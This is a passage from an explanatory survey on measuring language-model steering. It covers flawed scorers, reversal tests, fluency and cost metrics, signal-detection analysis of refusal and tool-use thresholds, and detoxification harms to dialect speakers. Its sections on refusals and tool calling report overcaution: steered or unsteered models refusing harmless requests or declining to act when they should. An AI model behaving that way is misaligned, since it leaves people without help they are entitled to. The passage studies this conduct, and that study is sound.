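The other remedy is to evaluate the outputs with a second scorer that played no part in steering, as Hu and colleagues did in their tests of selective steering. This works only as far as the two scorers make different mistakes, and reward models trained on the same preferences may share many of them. If researchers use the second scorer to choose the steering strength, it is no longer independent, and the final result needs a third scorer or fresh human labels. It is also useful to plot both scores at several strengths. Where the steering score rises and the independent score doesn't, quality has probably stopped improving.

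### A gain that came from the scoring code

A scorer can also be wrong because of how a researcher calculates the result. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found such a problem when they retested DoLa, a decoding method meant to make models more factual. DoLa compares the token probabilities at a model's final layer with those the model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. It favours the tokens whose probability has risen most, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers.

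The original DoLa paper used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which scores each possible answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so extra tokens can't raise the total. But the paper skipped the softmax and added up raw scores, which were all positive, so every extra token raised the total. A ten-token answer scoring 0.5 per token would beat a four-token answer scoring 1 per token, by 5 to 4. In several questions, the correct answer was the longest.

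The table shows the share of probability on correct answers, calculated with the softmax.

| Model | Unsteered | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The original paper reported 0.64 for Llama 1 7B, so about half of that gain came from the missing softmax. The other half may be overstated, because Da Silva and colleagues picked the settings with the best accuracy on a related TruthfulQA measure. With the filter strength they attribute to the original paper, the score was only 0.44. They also raised the scores of an unsteered model by adding a constant to all its logits and skipping the softmax. Adding a constant leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from the scoring.

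Of the ten models tested, only Llama 1 and Pythia clearly improved on TruthfulQA. The paper suggests this is because the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose at the same layer in the models it examined, so comparing layers did little to separate them.

The same study also tested function vectors and task vectors, which both replace the examples in a prompt with a change to the model's hidden states. It used up to 36 models and 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In 20% of model–task combinations, function vectors reached at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five examples in the prompt. An extensive search for better settings raised that share to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. These tasks don't involve values, but the results show that generalising from a steering result on one or two models is risky.

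### Steering in the opposite direction

If steering towards politeness works for the intended reason, steering away from it should make outputs less polite. When both directions raise the score, something other than politeness is affecting it, such as shorter replies or a style that the scorer rates highly. Suppose the pass rate is 60% without steering, 72% with a bias and 66% with the same bias reversed. If the effects add up, 9 of the 12 points gained come from steering in either direction, and only (72 − 66)/2 = 3 depend on the direction.

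Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) applied this check to Self-Debiasing in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*. This decoding method runs the model a second time with a description such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" before the prompt, then lowers the probability of tokens that the description makes more likely. Morabito and colleagues replaced the descriptions with their opposites, random letters or blanks. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large wrote toxic text on 1,200 highly toxic prompts, as scored by Perspective.

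| Description | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| No steering | 51.9% |
| Original ("rude, disrespectful…") | 24.4% |
| Opposite ("polite, respectful…") | 31.7% |
| Random letters | 37.9% |
| Blank | 45.2% |

Steering away from polite language, which should have made the model more toxic, produced nearly three quarters of the original reduction in toxicity, and random letters produced half. The method did reduce measured toxicity, but mostly not because of the content of the descriptions. One possible reason is that GPT-2 was too weak to distinguish between them. Morabito and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to be polite or rude, which worked in both directions on GPT-3 but failed the reversal test on GPT-2.

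A reversal can fail even when the scorer is accurate, because a model that already puts a lot of weight on security has little room to move further in that direction, as Kim and colleagues found. A reversal can also succeed with a faulty scorer. For example, a scorer that only counts mentions of safety would respond to a bias on "safe" in both directions, and only people reading a sample of outputs from both directions could detect the fault.

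## Measuring what steering costs

If the criterion is that outputs contain no insults, a model that answers every question with "I'd rather not say" has a criterion rate of 100%, even with a perfect scorer. A higher rate is worth having only if the text is still readable and the model can still perform its tasks. Researchers can check this in several ways, but each can miss serious damage.

### Fluency, repetition and coherence

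The usual fluency measure, perplexity under a separate model, gives better scores to dull text, as the Shakespeare example showed. It also averages over tokens, so predictable words can make up for a nonsensical one. If the scoring model gives 19 of a text's 20 tokens a probability of 1/4 and the last, an absurd word, a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is 5.9. A livelier text in which every token has a probability of 1/6 gets a slightly worse score of 6.

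Text stuck in a loop is very predictable, so papers often add a measure of diversity. *UniDetox*, for example, reports only a minor loss of diversity. A common choice is the share of n-grams (sequences of n tokens) that are distinct. Entesari and colleagues multiply the shares for n = 2, 3 and 4. A sentence of six different words, written twice in a row, scores 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9 = 0.22. But a string of random words can score a perfect 1. A model that gives the same reply to every prompt can also score 1, because the measure only covers repetition within a single reply. Longer replies tend to score lower, since ordinary phrases recur.

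Their coherence score compares the prompt and the reply using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A reply that just copied the prompt would get the highest possible score.

Neither score reflected how much steering had changed the model's predictions. On the smallest model, AISP scored 0.726 for diversity and 0.663 for coherence, close to best-of-n's 0.688 and 0.671. Yet in the separate test described earlier, AISP shifted the same model's token predictions by 304 nats. According to the paper, these scores don't establish closeness to the original model or factual accuracy.

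Human raters can miss damage too. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked annotators whether text from a 1.4-billion-parameter model was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt. None of the detoxification methods changed these ratings by more than 4%. But the strictest filtering of the training data cut accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 50.1% to 34.9%. Filtering changes training rather than decoding, but steering could also reduce a model's ability while leaving its text fluent.

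### Accuracy, habits and refusals

Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but they must be large enough to detect small losses. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) steered six open models to continue text in that dialect instead of switching to standard English. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K changed by at most 2.5 points, which was within sampling error. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but a loss of a point or two is still possible. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are also weak evidence about the quality of long replies.

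Some side effects don't change whether an answer is correct. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B's hidden states that tracks the model's confidence in its current approach. Steering towards more confidence made the model correct itself less often on maths problems and write code with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects). A benchmark that only runs the code wouldn't detect the missing comments.

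Steering for safety can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Evaluators measure this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate on these prompts is misleading on its own, because a model that never refuses anything scores perfectly. It needs to be reported with the refusal rate on harmful prompts.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

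Time is the simplest overhead to measure, but papers often compare methods by holding something else equal. Entesari and colleagues, for example, matched the number of responses. With 256 responses per prompt on the smallest model, best-of-n took 24 seconds and MISVO took 49. MISVO also used about three times as much memory. Best-of-n could have drawn about 500 responses in those 49 seconds, so matching the number of responses favours MISVO. These timings are for one prompt at a time, and the ratios could differ on a busy server that processes many prompts together.

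The fairest way to compare how much steering methods damage the text is a strength sweep, which involves running each method at several strengths and plotting the criterion rate against KL divergence or a quality measure. Best-of-n can go on the same plot, using the bound given earlier.

Suppose a reply has 20 independent steps. At each step, the model has a 5% chance of writing an insult and a 15% chance of writing a harmless word that is common in toxic text, such as "her". The criterion is that the reply contains no insult. A wide list penalises both the insults and the harmless words, while a narrow list penalises only insults but misses a fifth of them.

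| Bias | Wide list: pass rate | Wide list: KL, nats | Narrow list: pass rate | Narrow list: KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 36% | 0 |
| −1 | 65% | 1.02 | 60% | 0.21 |
| −2 | 85% | 2.49 | 72% | 0.48 |
| −5 | 99% | 4.26 | 81% | 0.78 |

The wide list has a higher pass rate than the narrow list at every bias. But to keep divergence at 0.78 nats, the wide list's bias can be only −0.84, which gives a pass rate of 61%, compared with 81% for the narrow list. The ranking reverses because most of the wide list's divergence comes from suppressing harmless words. The sweep also shows that the narrow list's pass rate can't exceed 81%, even if every word on it is banned. Someone who needs a pass rate of 95% would have to use the wide list or find a better method.

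A sweep can also show how much of the divergence was necessary. If p is the original pass rate and r the new one, the smallest possible KL divergence is

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln( (1 − r)/(1 − p) )

To reach this minimum, steering must raise the probability of every passing output by the same factor and lower the probability of every failing output by another common factor. Raising the pass rate from 36% to 81% takes at least 0.42 nats, and the narrow list used nearly twice that. Raising it from 36% to 99% takes at least 0.97 nats, and the wide list used more than four times that.

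Testing each method at a single setting is rarely enough to compare them. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steered GPT-2 and a small Gemma model with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate components. Toxicity kept falling as the strength rose, and the method beat existing ones at higher strengths in later layers, so its rank depended on both the strength and the layer. Researchers should also choose the strength on different prompts from those they use to measure the final result, which An and colleagues did not do in their sweep. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 1,000 pairs of texts to choose the strength and another 2,000 to measure the effect.

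KL divergence measures how much the outputs changed but not whether the change did any harm, so a sweep against KL should include at least one quality measure.

### A changed tendency or better judgement

If steering makes a model refuse more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or just more inclined to refuse. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones it refuses. Then

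d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. The other quantity, c, is the threshold for refusing, and a higher value means the model is more reluctant to refuse. (The theory calls c the criterion, which is unrelated to a value criterion.)

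| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Steered, lower threshold | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Steered, better judgement | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Both steered models refuse 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the unsteered model does. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, the steered model with the lower threshold refuses one more harmful request and 99 more harmless ones.

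#### When models act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied this theory to whether a model should act at all. On a benchmark of when to call a tool, Gemma 2 9B was 65% accurate and Phi-3.5-mini was 64% accurate. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have, so they would need steering in opposite directions.

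To compare thresholds between models, the researchers wrote 1,880 questions about whether to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A rule computes the evidence x, which is how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the situation, and the right answer is yes if x is positive. For each model, they fitted the curve

P(yes) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−a(x − x₀)) )

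Here a is the sensitivity and x₀ the threshold. Of the 21 models whose threshold was well determined with reasoning turned off, 18 had a threshold above zero, meaning they said yes too rarely. Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a model family, but size didn't determine the threshold, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds of opposite sign. The exact thresholds are less reliable than their signs, because nine of the 21 models never said yes more than half the time at any level of evidence.

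Part of this reluctance was a bias towards the word "no". When asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of 16 models still mostly answered no. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check by asking Qwen whether its answer was *incorrect*. Steering towards confidence then produced fewer yes answers, so it hadn't simply made the model say yes more often.

#### What steering moved

Dong and colleagues found a vector that predicted each model's own yes or no answers and added it to the hidden states during generation. On 600 tool-calling examples, all five models in the main test called the tool more often. The Mistral model's call rate rose most, from 37% to 55%, while its accuracy fell by 3 points. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points in every model.

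This alone doesn't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because the researchers considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. The effect was also doubtful for two of the five models. On Qwen3.5-27B it was no larger than that of random vectors, and on Phi-4 it didn't replicate on examples not used to choose the strength.

#### How training compared

The researchers then trained each of four models once to imitate a steered copy of itself and once on the correct answers. The table gives results on questions left out of training before any training, after imitation, and after training on the answers, in that order.

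| Model | Sensitivity | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55, 1.09 | 2.33, −2.11, −0.02 | 60%, 64%, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73, 1.22 | 1.88, 0.86, 0.18 | 65%, 70%, 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, 0.35, 1.56 | 2.17, 0.30, −0.41 | 59%, 61%, 83% |
| Mistral 24B | 0.59, 0.42, 1.16 | above 3, 0.19, 0.08 | 59%, 62%, 79% |

Training the models to imitate steered copies lowered the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity, although the test couldn't rule out a meaningful change for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Training them on the correct answers improved both threshold and sensitivity. Since both methods involve training, the difference probably comes from the training data, because the steered copies carried no information about which answers were right.

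The gain in sensitivity didn't carry over reliably to other benchmarks, but the threshold for acting fell in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score. Accuracy rose where the threshold had been too high and usually fell where it had already been too low.

A fixed logit bias on "yes" adds the same number to the gap between "yes" and "no" on every question, so it can only move the threshold, though that can still be useful. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples to set the direction and strength, a bias on the answer token did at least as well as the vector in 19 of 20 cases, but always steering towards action reduced accuracy in 12 of 25 cases. Methods that bring in new information, such as a reward predictor or an expert model, might also raise sensitivity, but these experiments didn't test them.

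### Costs that fall unevenly

Steering can reduce a model's performance much more for some groups of people than the average shows. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how well GPT-2 Medium predicted harmless tweets before and after detoxification. Detoxifying with PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

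Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. The ratio climbed to almost 400 as GeDi's strength increased. A ratio of 400 is a difference of 6 nats per token, and a few tokens with probabilities near zero can account for much of it. Human raters found a smaller gap in the same direction. In a test with 50 prompts per dialect, they judged GeDi's text to be more on topic than unsteered text only half as often after African-American English prompts as after White-aligned ones.

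Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments used by the detoxification methods. Annotators often misjudged African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so the classifiers learned to treat the dialect and mentions of minority identities as signs of toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues found similar gaps, though mainly after filtering the training data. Their original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. The original model already predicted African-American English tweets less well, and filtering widened the gap.

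A small gap in perplexity can hide a large change in how often a group appears in the outputs. If a filter on finished outputs accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. Suppose a filter accepts each text about women with probability 1% and always accepts other texts. On a 100-token text about women, the loss rises by at most 0.046 nats per token, or about 5% in perplexity, yet these texts become up to 100 times rarer relative to the others. Researchers therefore also have to count how often each group appears.

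Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 tests on current chat models. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports that its method reduced toxicity evenly across 13 marginalised groups, but this result doesn't show how well the model writes about them. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods can still suppress legitimate dialect and identity-related expression, and calls for benchmarks that measure what detoxification preserves.

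Newer models still handle African American English worse than standard English before any detoxification. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini tended to underuse the dialect's grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six models it tested assigned lower perplexity to standard English continuations, even after text in the dialect.

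Steering reduced that preference. When the context was in African-American English, the steered models picked the matching continuation on 50% to 66% of multiple-choice questions, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. The side effects were again uneven, this time between models. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% for five of them and by 19.4% for Phi-3.
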